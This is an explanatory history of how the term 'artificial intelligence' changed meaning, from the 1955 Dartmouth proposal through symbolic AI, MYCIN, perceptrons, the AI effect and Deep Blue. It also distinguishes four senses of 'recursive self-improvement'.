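# How the Meaning of "Artificial Intelligence" Has Changed, and What "Recursive Self-Improvement" Means in That History

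## What the words cover and how a change of meaning is traced

"Artificial intelligence" (AI) is the name of a research field that began in the 1950s, and it now also refers to the products that came out of that field. "Recursive self-improvement" is a newer phrase for AI that helps to make better AI, though people disagree about how much more it should imply. The older term's meaning has changed a lot. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed "a 2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence". In February 2026 the polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) told Americans that "Some thermostats use artificial intelligence (AI)" to learn a household's heating and cooling patterns, and asked whether they had one.

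The phrase names a subject of research in the first sentence, something nobody had yet built. In the second it names a component, like a battery or a sensor, and 13% of the people with a thermostat said theirs had it. The first use is also more ambitious, since the 1955 proposal rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, which nobody expects of a thermostat.

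At least three things can change independently: the definition people give the term, the systems they apply it to, and the aim they attach to it.

Definitions vary a good deal even within one year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts wrote for governments, defines AI in its glossary as machine-based models or systems that can do "tasks that typically require human intelligence". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as "Non-biological intelligence". Pew used to open one of its questions by saying that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with speech and picture recognition as examples. In 2026 it asked the question without a definition.

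The wording of a definition can stay the same while the systems it covers change. Which tasks "typically require human intelligence" depends on the date, because machines keep taking over some of them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports the first type of AI that 5,119 adults thought of. Of these adults, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, 7% images and videos, and fewer than 0.5% driverless cars. Pew had never asked this question before, so the figures show what people now associate with the term but cannot show whether that has changed.

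The aim is the easiest of the three to overlook. A company that sells thermostats can use the field's methods to keep rooms comfortable and customers satisfied without sharing the field's original purpose. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, accordingly distinguish two current meanings of "AI": a research programme to create computer-based agents that can reach goals, and the methods used in that programme, which many people also use outside it.

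A label can also change while the things it covers stay the same. In September 2026, a White House order directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the order left the legal definitions unchanged. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

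### Kinds of change

Linguists largely agree on the ways a word's meaning can change, which de Sá, Da Silveira and Pruski (2024) review in a survey of computational work on the subject. Four of these ways matter here.

Narrowing restricts a word to fewer things. Someone who says "I asked AI" almost certainly means a chatbot and not a chess program. Broadening extends a word to more things, as when "AI" spread from a research programme to a wide range of methods. In splitting, a new term takes over part of the old meaning. "Artificial general intelligence" now names the aim of a machine with human breadth, which "artificial intelligence" once named alone. Methods can also split off under new names, and Erler and Müller mention "pattern recognition" and "data mining" as names under which parts of the programme continued.

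The fourth kind of change is transfer from a field to its products. Linguists call the general pattern metonymy, in which a word comes to mean something closely associated with its old meaning, as "board" went from meaning a table to meaning the people who sit round it. In the case of AI, the change is visible in the grammar. The 1955 proposal uses "artificial intelligence" without an article, as one would use "chemistry". The Singapore glossary uses "AI" as a countable noun when it describes an agent as "An AI which can make plans". A few lines away, the same glossary defines AI as "Non-biological intelligence", which is uncountable, so it contains both uses.

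The meaning of "AI" can widen in one group's usage while it narrows in another's. Pew's respondents thought of chatbots first, and no household appliance had its own category among their answers. Yet the questionnaire also applied "AI" to thermostats, doorbells and vacuum cleaners. Of the people with a thermostat, 83% said theirs did not use AI. Some of them must own a plain thermostat, and others may own a learning one that they would not call AI, but the survey does not distinguish between these groups.

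### Technical terms

A symbolic program applies rules that a person wrote. A symbolic thermostat might contain the rule "if it is a weekday, after six, and below 19 degrees, turn on the heating", and anyone who reads the rule can see why the heating came on.

A trained model gets its behaviour from data instead. A training procedure gradually changes numbers in the model, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit recorded examples, such as a month of the owner's adjustments. Nobody writes the rule down, and it is often hard to work out from the numbers afterwards. Such methods are called machine learning.

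A neural network is a trained model made of many simple units in layers. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a parameter, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. Training adjusts the parameters. People call this deep learning when the network has many layers and the training uses a lot of data.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. They usually train it further to follow instructions. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a system that combines an LLM with an interface, content filters and other parts.

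An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web. In most current agents, an LLM produces a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input, and this repeats until the task ends.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A high score is good evidence of how well a system does those tasks, but weaker evidence about anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

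Computing power, or "compute", means the chips, software and data centres needed to develop and run AI. "Compute" can also mean an amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point).

### Ways of tracing a term

The obvious place to start is a founding document, which gives a date and states the aim in its proposers' own words. However, it cannot show that anyone else understood the phrase in the same way, and people who propose a project have reasons to promise a lot. Some terms have no such document. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the origin of "recursive self-improvement" unclear and only suggests a plausible first user.

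Definitions in textbooks and glossaries are easy to arrange by date. Successive editions of one textbook are best, since the same authors are answering the same question. But people who write definitions are partly deciding how others should use the word, and everyday use may be quite different. Definitions also vary within a single year. The 2026 glossaries of the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus differ so much that a similar gap between a textbook of 1990 and one of 2010 is not, by itself, much evidence of change.

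The choice of sources also matters, because two careful collections can give different histories of nearly the same phrase. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected quotations from more than two dozen publications between 1965 and 2026 and found that most of the terms authors coin are never reused. The quoted writers write mainly about economic growth and the future of AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of machine-learning research, uses "self-improvement" for much more modest things, such as a model revising its own answer before giving it or training on text it produced. None of the systems it names as examples of these uses appears in Cunningham's list.

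Word counts cover far more text. The investigator counts how often a term occurs each year in a large collection and divides by the total number of words for that year. The result measures how much attention the term received, but does not show what people meant by it. It also inherits the faults of the collection. Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, point out that digitisation is uneven across regions, institutions and genres, and that recent decades often dominate while earlier ones are sparse. They also stress the gap between words and concepts. A count of "artificial intelligence" misses a researcher who continued to work on AI under the name "data mining".

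To get at meaning, one can look at the words that appear near a term. In the 1980s the sociologist Michel Callon and others introduced co-word analysis, which records how often keywords occur together in scientific papers and so maps which problems, methods and objects a research community connects. Later methods turn the typical surroundings of a word into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that words with similar company get similar vectors. To compare two periods, researchers train one set of vectors on each, line the two sets up, and compute the cosine of the angle between the word's old vector **u** and its new one **v**:

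cos θ = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

A value near 1 means that the word still appears alongside much the same words as before, and lower values indicate more change in the words around it.

This measurement is less exact than it looks. A model with one vector per word averages all of a word's senses, so it would blur together "artificial intelligence" the field and the "artificial intelligence" in the thermostat. De Sá and colleagues also argue that the angle is not the best way to identify narrowing or broadening. Results depend on the model's design and settings too. In a case study of the word "racism" that Zichert and Simons describe, models trained on the same texts gave divergent results when these varied. Early studies announced general laws, for instance that a word's frequency affects how its meaning changes, but de Sá and colleagues report that the laws failed or became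 weaker when other researchers reduced the bias in the models and data.

Newer language models give each occurrence of a word its own vector, which helps with the averaging problem. Researchers can then sort the occurrences into groups that may correspond to senses. But someone still has to choose the number of groups and decide what each one means, and a model trained on recent text may represent a word in an old sentence as if it had today's meaning. A second, simpler check is a sensible remedy. When Zichert and others traced the word "virtual" through physics texts from 1924 to 2022, they compared the model's results with the nouns that "virtual" most often accompanies. One could do the same for "AI" by counting how often "research", "system" or "chatbot" follows it in each decade.

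Any method that works on text alone will miss some changes in meaning. Zichert and Simons note that scientific concepts also depend on instruments and laboratory practice, so a history of "AI" has to look at what people built as well as what they called it.

### Four senses of recursive self-improvement

A search for "recursive self-improvement" has the added difficulty that the phrase stands for several claims of very different strength. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports "a lot of confusion" from this, and two of its researchers and their co-authors gave up using it as a technical term. There are four senses to keep apart:

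- Self-rewriting: one program redesigns its own code and so becomes better at redesigning it.
- Feedback: any process in which AI helps to make better AI.
- Acceleration: feedback strong enough to make progress speed up by itself.
- Autonomy: an AI system designs and builds its successor without human work.

The weakest claim is feedback, meaning that a technology contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this could describe almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Feedback also does not require a program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a research arrangement spread over AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, where gains in one cycle add to the capacity for the next. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process refers back to itself, and "recursive auto-improvement"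 would do equally well.

Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. An AI system might build its successor with no human help and still make slower progress each time, because the next improvement is harder to find. Progress might also speed up while people are still involved in the research. The claim that "recursive self-improvement has begun" can therefore be true in the feedback sense while being false in the autonomy sense.

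## How the field was named, 1955 to 1956

In 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, wanted to bring together the scientists he knew who were interested in intelligent machines to work on the subject for a summer. Three others signed his proposal: Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information. They dated it 31 August 1955 and sent it to the Rockefeller Foundation two days later. The proposal is the earliest known document to use "artificial intelligence" as the name of a research subject.

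### The conjecture and the seven topics

McCarthy and colleagues conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. For this to be true, each feature of intelligence must have a precise description, and that description must be enough to build the simulation from. The description could be, for example, a list of rules, a diagram of connected neurons, or a procedure for learning from experience. Because the conjecture is only that a machine could simulate intelligence, people who disagree about whether such a machine really thinks can still accept it.

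The proposers then listed seven aspects of what they called "the artificial intelligence problem". The first was automatic computers, where they thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good programs, not the machines' speed or memory. The second was language, the most plainly symbolic topic on the list. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, so forming a generalization means admitting a new word, along with rules about what sentences containing it imply.

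The third topic, neuron nets, was about how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. The fourth was the size of a calculation. A machine that can check answers could solve a problem by trying every possible answer, but this is inefficient, and the proposers wanted a theory of complexity to measure efficiency. In the short fifth item, they supposed that a truly intelligent machine would improve itself. The sixth topic was how machines could form abstractions from "sensory and other data". The last was a conjecture that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by including some randomness, which intuition has to guide.

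The four also attached individual research plans, and three of these have little to do with symbols. Shannon wanted to study reliable computing with unreliable parts, and to design model brains alongside model environments, starting with very simple ones. Minsky described a machine that learns by trial and error from a criterion of "success" or "failure", and hoped it would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions there first. Today this would count as reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. Rochester wanted a machine to show originality, and thought it would probably need randomness to overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". He admitted that his work on simulated neuron nets had not yet produced a way to solve problems that require originality. Only McCarthy planned to work on language, and he hoped to construct an artificial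 one in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress.

So "artificial intelligence" did not originally mean symbolic AI, although symbolic methods later dominated the field for decades.

Histories often quote a neater definition from the same period, getting machines to do things that people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving". Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, quotes it as part of the proposal, though she notes that it is missing from the copy owned by her husband Ray, who took part in the summer project. The sentence actually comes from a mailing list that McCarthy sent out afterwards. In 1955 the proposers wanted to describe intelligence and simulate it, whereas the later definition requires only behaviour that people would call intelligent. A chess program that plays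 well by methods unlike any human's meets the later definition, but it is doubtful whether it simulates a feature of intelligence.

### The other names

The phrase "artificial intelligence" was in use before 1955. The linguist Mark Liberman found it in a 1792 book on Euclid, where it means something like expert understanding (*The history of "artificial intelligence"*, Language Log, 2023). A reader of his post pointed out a 1951 science-fiction story about a robot with "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". Liberman also observes that the four proposers used the phrase without quotation marks or any other sign that they were introducing a term. Its use for a field seems to have been new in 1955, though the field already had several names.

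The best-known alternative was cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system compares its state with a goal and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. Under this name, the field would have studied organisms and machines together and emphasized devices that regulate themselves through continuous (analog) signals. Programs that reason in words or logic would have had a less obvious place in it.

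"Automata studies" was the most modest option. Shannon and McCarthy were already editing a collection of papers with that title on the mathematics of abstract machines. People would have expected researchers in a field with this name to prove theorems about what such machines can do, but not to build one that thinks.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, called their work "complex information processing". The name suited them because they wanted to explain human thinking as well as automate it, and it described something that people and computers might both do. But it did not state that goal, and a payroll program also processes information, though Simon did not believe that a computer running one was thinking.

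"Machine intelligence" is the term closest in meaning to the name McCarthy chose. The British mathematician Alan Turing had been considering the idea since at least 1941. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to hidden players and tries to tell which is which. This approach would have committed the field to a test of performance without claiming that intelligence can be described precisely. Turing's approach probably had little influence on the choice of name at Dartmouth. In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) recalled asking a panel of AI researchers, around 1979, who had read Turing's paper early in their AI work, and none said they had.

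"Artificial intelligence" was a narrower term than "giant brains" and "thinking machines", which the public used. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes a popular 1949 book by Edmund Berkeley. Berkeley called a machine a mechanical brain if it could handle information, move it between its parts and flexibly control the order of its operations. His readers could build one from relays, two light bulbs and paper tape. The Dartmouth proposers reserved "intelligence" for things that were hard to program, such as learning, forming concepts and using language. Haigh calls this a retreat from the radical idea that every digital computer was already thinking.

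### McCarthy's reasons, and the documents

More than thirty years later, McCarthy gave two reasons for choosing the name. The first, in his short memoir *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), was his dissatisfaction with *Automata Studies*. Shannon had wanted a title that would not seem arrogant and had ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers they received "pedestrian", and he decided to "nail the flag to the mast" when naming the summer study. In the 1988 review, he wrote that one purpose of the new term was to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback "seemed misguided". He also wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or having to argue with him.

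These reasons are compatible, since a bold name could serve both purposes. But McCarthy wrote the memoir from memory and got some details wrong. He gave the sum requested as $15,000, when the figure in the proposal is $13,500, and wrongly listed Oliver Selfridge, an associate of Wiener's group, among the signatories. McCarthy also vaguely remembered coming across the name before, so he may not have coined it in 1955.

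*Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) draws on unpublished archives and describes the relationships between the three subjects in the 1950s as complex. The surviving documents support this description but only partly support McCarthy's account.

The documents fit this account well as far as Wiener himself is concerned. The proposal does not use the word "cybernetics". In May 1956 McCarthy expected eleven people to attend, and Wiener was not among them. Nor was he among the 47 people on the mailing list after the summer. Another participant, Trenchard More, did put Wiener on a list, as the 30th of 32 names, but that list included people whose attendance someone had only suggested.

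However, the Dartmouth project still covered much of the subject matter of cybernetics. Neuron nets were one of the seven topics, and Shannon proposed to work on brain models. Warren McCulloch, who had helped to found the theory of neuron nets, came to Dartmouth that summer. So did the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who on 23 July mentioned a new book, *Introduction to Cybernetics*, and gave a talk on the homeostat, which he had invented. It was the kind of machine from which McCarthy wanted to distance the field. The homeostat was an electromechanical device with four magnetic needles. When a needle swung too far, the device rewired some of its own connections, and it repeated this until all four needles settled. According to the notes that Solomonoff reproduces, it had no memory of earlier solutions, so an old problem took as long to solve as it had the first time.

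McCarthy also wrote in 1988 that "we weren't considering human behavior" except as a clue to good ways of doing tasks. That may be true of McCarthy, but it describes his co-signatories poorly. Rochester thought a machine could be made original either by finding out how the brain does it and copying that, or by writing programs for problems that need originality. He had put most of his effort so far into the first approach.

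There was also a technical difference behind the change of name. McCarthy held that the key to AI was programming computers rather than building special machines, and that this idea was first publicly emphasized at Dartmouth. This idea is consistent with the first topic in the proposal, and it distinguishes a theorem-proving program from a homeostat more clearly than any remark about Wiener does.

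### The summer of 1956

McCarthy had planned for six people to stay for the whole Dartmouth workshop, three for four weeks and two for two weeks. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. The workshop ran for about eight weeks from 18 June, although many histories give its length as six. Solomonoff's list of attendees has twenty entries, one of them unnamed. Between three and eight people attended on a typical day, and four attended during the whole week of 16 July.

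The most advanced work shown was the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw that looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. It treated reasoning as a search through a tree in which each branch was a sequence of possible steps. Because the number of branches grows very quickly, the program used rules of thumb (heuristics) to drop the unpromising ones. Simon had told students, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine", although at that point the two had only simulated the program on paper. McCarthy recalled that the only other results from running programs came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers, while he and Minsky had theories.

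The others were less impressed by the Logic Theorist than its later fame suggests. Minsky said the reason for this "perhaps surprisingly casual acceptance" was that he had already sketched a similar search procedure for a geometry program and worked through it by hand in an hour or so.

On 7 August McCarthy tried to interest the group in a joint project on chess, and Ray Solomonoff wrote down the responses. Minsky was "very much against chess" and preferred geometry. Samuel thought checkers would do as well, Rochester wanted to solve problems from a probability textbook instead, and Shannon was interested in chess but doubted its relevance to "the art. int. problem". Selfridge was willing to go along. No group project came of this.

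They also disagreed about method, and the disagreement looks more important now than it may have then. Selfridge thought that learning required some statistics and that deductive logic was "rather useless" for certain machines. McCarthy disagreed, and worried that probabilistic methods would produce too many possibilities to search. Ray Solomonoff was the only participant to work entirely on induction from examples, and he circulated a paper about it, *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956). Minsky later said that these ideas replaced his earlier neural-network approach. Grace Solomonoff's history may overstate that influence, because it relies mainly on her husband's notes and gives what she calls a "Ray's eye view", but the claim comes from Minsky himself. If Minsky is right, a researcher who studied learning prompted one of the moves from neural networks to symbols in 1956.

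The summer project produced no final report, and its participants judged it differently. Trenchard More felt that many of the others had been an influence. Ray Solomonoff noted that the project "wasn't very suggestive" and had shown "how poor most thought in this field is". McCarthy wrote that there was "no real joint work" and that people mostly continued what they had been doing.

The name spread slowly. In his notes from the workshop, Ray Solomonoff used "T.M.", for thinking machine, alongside "art. int.". Newell and Simon continued to say "complex information processing" for some years. A British symposium in 1958 was titled *Mechanization of Thought Processes*, and an Edinburgh series to which McCarthy contributed in 1979 was still called *Machine Intelligence*. McCarthy, who chose the name, attributed its eventual success to people coming to see the importance of "expressing the long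 term goal in the name of the field". He also remarked that the organizations that resisted it longest "didn't contribute much to the subject".

### A hypothesis or a banner

The name "artificial intelligence" can be read as stating a scientific hypothesis or as a way to win funding and mark off a field. Haigh takes the second view, arguing that AI began as a "brand" that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals, win support and strengthen their position in the new discipline of computer science. The brand covered research that already existed under other names, including neural networks and automata theory.

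The record of the grant gives little support to the idea that the name "artificial intelligence" brought in money, even though its first known use is in the grant application. McCarthy approached the Rockefeller Foundation in February 1955, and in June he and Shannon went to see Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, who doubted that funds would be available. The application then asked for $7,200 in salaries for six academics, $1,400 for two graduate students, and the rest for travel, rent, secretarial work and contingencies. The stated total is $13,500, although the items add up to $13,000. The foundation gave $7,500, according to both McCarthy and the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. Morison wrote in a letter that the proposal justified "a modest gamble" but that there was great hesitancy about risking more. In the same letter, he called the subject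 "this new field of mathematical models for thought" rather than "artificial intelligence".

The name may have been more useful later. When McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT in 1958 that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory, he responded with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare", and McCarthy gives the Dartmouth project some of the credit. In the 1960s, ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, provided much larger sums. McCarthy credits this funding to two things unrelated to the field's name: the agency's new money and the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had argued that the military was building large command systems without supporting the basic science.

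The evidence about territory is stronger. McCarthy explained the name mostly by talking about other researchers, whose papers he found dull or whose leadership he did not want, and he hardly mentioned the conjecture. Haigh also gives a 1960s example in which the label depended more on who did the work than on what the work was. A California team programming a robot published a route-finding algorithm called A*, closely related to an earlier one by Edsger Dijkstra. A*'s creators became prominent in AI, while Dijkstra's work had no connection with it. On the other hand, Haigh cites Stephanie Dick's study of later theorem-proving programs, which were far more capable than the Logic Theorist but were not presented as mirroring human thought. Nobody branded these as AI, so in that case the label did roughly follow the original idea.

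The conjecture could be false, but it would be very hard to refute. In the 1988 review, McCarthy held that anyone who wants to show that something is impossible has to prove a theorem. By that standard, a disappointing summer, or even thirty disappointing years, would count for little against the conjecture. Still, the proposers did derive a research agenda from it, though most of that agenda would also have fit under cybernetics or machine intelligence. They probably proposed the research because they believed the conjecture, and gave it a new name because they wanted a separate field.

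## Symbolic programs, solved problems and the years when researchers avoided the name

The Dartmouth proposal included neuron nets, brain models and learning by trial and error. By the 1970s, when the field got its own textbooks, "artificial intelligence" in practice meant symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit, human-written rules to symbols. The stated definition had not narrowed. In *Semantic Information Processing*, a collection of papers he edited in 1968, Marvin Minsky described AI as the science of making machines do "things that would require intelligence if done by men". This is close to the behavioural definition from the time of the Dartmouth project, and it applies to a network that learns to recognize faces as well as to a program that proves theorems. But the programs in Minsky's collection were symbolic, so a student would have learned a narrower meaning from the examples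 than from the definition.

### The symbol hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out the theory behind symbolic AI in their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They defined a "physical symbol system" as a system with symbols, which are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. The system can interpret an expression that designates a process the system can carry out. General-purpose computers closely resemble physical symbol systems, and Newell and Simon believed that human minds are examples of them.

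Their hypothesis was that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any such system that is large enough can be organized to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as a human's, so the hypothesis narrowed the field's methods but left its aim as broad as it had been in 1955. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, a short qualitative law that guides where scientists look, and they accepted that it could be false.

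The word "necessary" leaves little room for other approaches. If every intelligent system is a symbol system, a network of neurons can be intelligent only by implementing one. Haigh explains in *The History of AI* that Newell and Simon saw neurons, real or simulated, as one of many possible physical media for symbols. A researcher who accepted this could study the symbols without studying the medium.

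Symbolic researchers changed their minds about what to put into their programs. Early programs relied on general search methods, but the number of possible sequences of actions grew too quickly. One response was to limit programs to small simulated worlds. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis, answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and its dialogue appeared in textbooks for decades. Winograd later said that he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program never worked reliably even for blocks. Another response was to give programs much more knowledge about their subject. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* describes this as a shift from a "power-based strategy" to a "knowledge-based approach".

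### One inference, step by step

Expert systems took the second route. Their builders, who called themselves knowledge engineers, interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as rules. MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program, advised doctors on bacterial infections. It started with about 200 rules and grew to about 500. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives these figures and the first rule used below, and the other two rules come from Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*. The patient in the example is invented, and a real consultation would try many more rules.

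MYCIN helps a doctor choose a drug for a patient infected with an unidentified organism. It works backwards from the question to the facts needed to answer it.

1. To choose a drug, the program needs the organism's identity. It retrieves the rules that lead to conclusions about identity. One of them, RULE036, states that if the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and is anaerobic (grows without oxygen), there is "suggestive evidence" of strength 0.6 that it is bacteroides.
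2. The program lacks these three facts, so it asks the doctor. The doctor is certain about the stain and the shape, which get a certainty factor of 1.0, and fairly sure that the organism is anaerobic, which gets 0.8. The scale runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).
3. A chain of conditions is only as certain as its weakest member, so the program takes the minimum, 0.8, and multiplies it by the strength of the rule: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
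4. Suppose another rule independently supports bacteroides with a certainty of 0.4. The program adds this to the part of the scale that is still open: 0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.69.
5. RULE060 lists drugs for bacteroides, each with a number. Clindamycin and chloramphenicol have 0.99, erythromycin 0.57, and two others less than 0.3.
6. The patient also has meningitis. RULE145 then excludes clindamycin and erythromycin, with certainty 1. Chloramphenicol is now at the top of the list.

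If the doctor typed WHY in response to a question, MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. An expert who disagreed with the advice could find the rule responsible and change it without rewriting the rest. MYCIN's numerical certainty factors were less well founded than they looked, because they were only informally based on probability theory.

Each step is a lookup, a comparison or a small sum. A reader may well conclude that the procedure involves no intelligence, although a doctor would need years of training to reach the same recommendation.

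### How neural networks came to count as something else

The best-known early neural network, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, also came from the late 1950s. It had a crude 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Training determined the weights, so the machine contained no readable statement like RULE036.

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how this kind of work left the field. In the 1950s everyone interested in mechanical accounts of the mind attended the same conferences. They disagreed about whether to describe intelligence with continuous quantities or programs, start with recognizing patterns or solving problems, take ideas from the physiology of the brain or from psychology, and build systems that learn or systems that perform. At first people held many combinations of these views, but by about 1965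 they had split into two camps. Those who favoured continuous quantities, recognition, brains and learning ended up in electrical engineering departments under the name "pattern recognition". Those who favoured programs, problem-solving, psychology and performance ended up in computer science departments and kept the name "AI".

Newell warned his readers that he was a partisan in this history, but he thought that "by almost any account" pattern recognition and AI should have been a single field. He recorded that recognizing a letter seemed trivial to AI researchers beside proving a theorem. Pattern recognition researchers replied that the abilities people share with animals are the hard ones, and that reasoning is an add-on. In 1971 the organizers of the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in London, decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

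Another common explanation is the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, in which Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights have severe limits. The simplest example is that no such network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Its output unit responds when the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must respond to either input alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must not respond to both together, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, or when neither is on, so t ≥ 0. But the first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t ≥ t because t ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the third condition.

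The result is correct, but it is unlikely to have caused the split because, if Newell is right, the two communities had separated about four years before the book appeared. The book probably helped to keep them apart. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave two sentences to learning programs that start from random networks, and said that none had succeeded. Patrick Winston's, the most widely adopted of the 1970s textbooks, did not mention neural networks. Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that eight people wrote the seven AI textbooks he found from 1971 to 1977, and that all eight had degrees from MIT or Stanford. A small group therefore had a lot of influence over what students elsewhere understood by "AI".

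### The AI effect

People also tend to stop calling a task "AI" once machines can do it, so the field's successes narrowed what the name covered. This tendency is called the AI effect, and the three writers usually credited with noticing it described slightly different things.

Douglas Hofstadter observed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that soon after someone programs a mental function, people stop regarding it as essential to real thinking. He credited the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler and phrased it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later gave his own wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which is about what people take human intelligence to be rather than what counts as AI. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history *Machines Who Think*, also from 1979, that whenever a program played good checkers or solved a simple problem, critics said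 "that's not thinking". In the 2004 edition she described a process that required no critics, in which useful programs became part of whatever business used them and AI researchers were left with the problems they had not yet solved.

Critics and absorption are separate causes, and there is evidence for both. Newell recalled that opponents of machine intelligence denied machines whatever ability seemed doubtful at the time. In the 1940s this was purpose, and in the 1950s it was intelligence. In the 1960s some said that machines might solve problems but could never really learn, although Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already been learning for years. As evidence of absorption, Hawley (2019) notes in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* that people increasingly say "facial recognition" instead of "AI" when a machine recognizes faces. Hawley thinks "That's not really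 AI, that's just..." can mean that the speaker reserves "AI" for human-level generality, or that a description of the mechanism has replaced the impression of intelligence.

Researchers contributed to the effect themselves. Haigh argues that they defined their task as programming computers to do what people did well and computers did badly. Under that definition, AI must shrink whenever ordinary programming improves. Under Minsky's definition, by contrast, a machine that diagnoses infections is still AI, however routine its work becomes, because a person still needs intelligence to do it. Taken literally, though, his definition also covers long division, and few people call a pocket calculator AI.

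### Chess

Chess is the best case for examining the AI effect, because well-known researchers wrote down beforehand what they thought a win would mean.

A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, and Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games. No machine can examine them all, and good players do not try to. It therefore seemed reasonable to think that a strong program would need judgement, planning and a way of seeing what matters. Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote in 1958 that someone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Newell and Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

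Shannon was more careful, writing that a solution would force people either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to restrict their concept of thinking further. He described the AI effect almost thirty years before Hofstadter did, and 47 years before a computer beat the world chess champion in a match and made his prediction testable.

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. In May 1997 it won the rematch in New York by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It used a basic method that Shannon had outlined. The program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores each final position, then works backward to choose a move, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chips to search more than 100 million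 positions a second. About 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king, could affect its score, and the designers tuned much of the scoring by hand with help from grandmasters.

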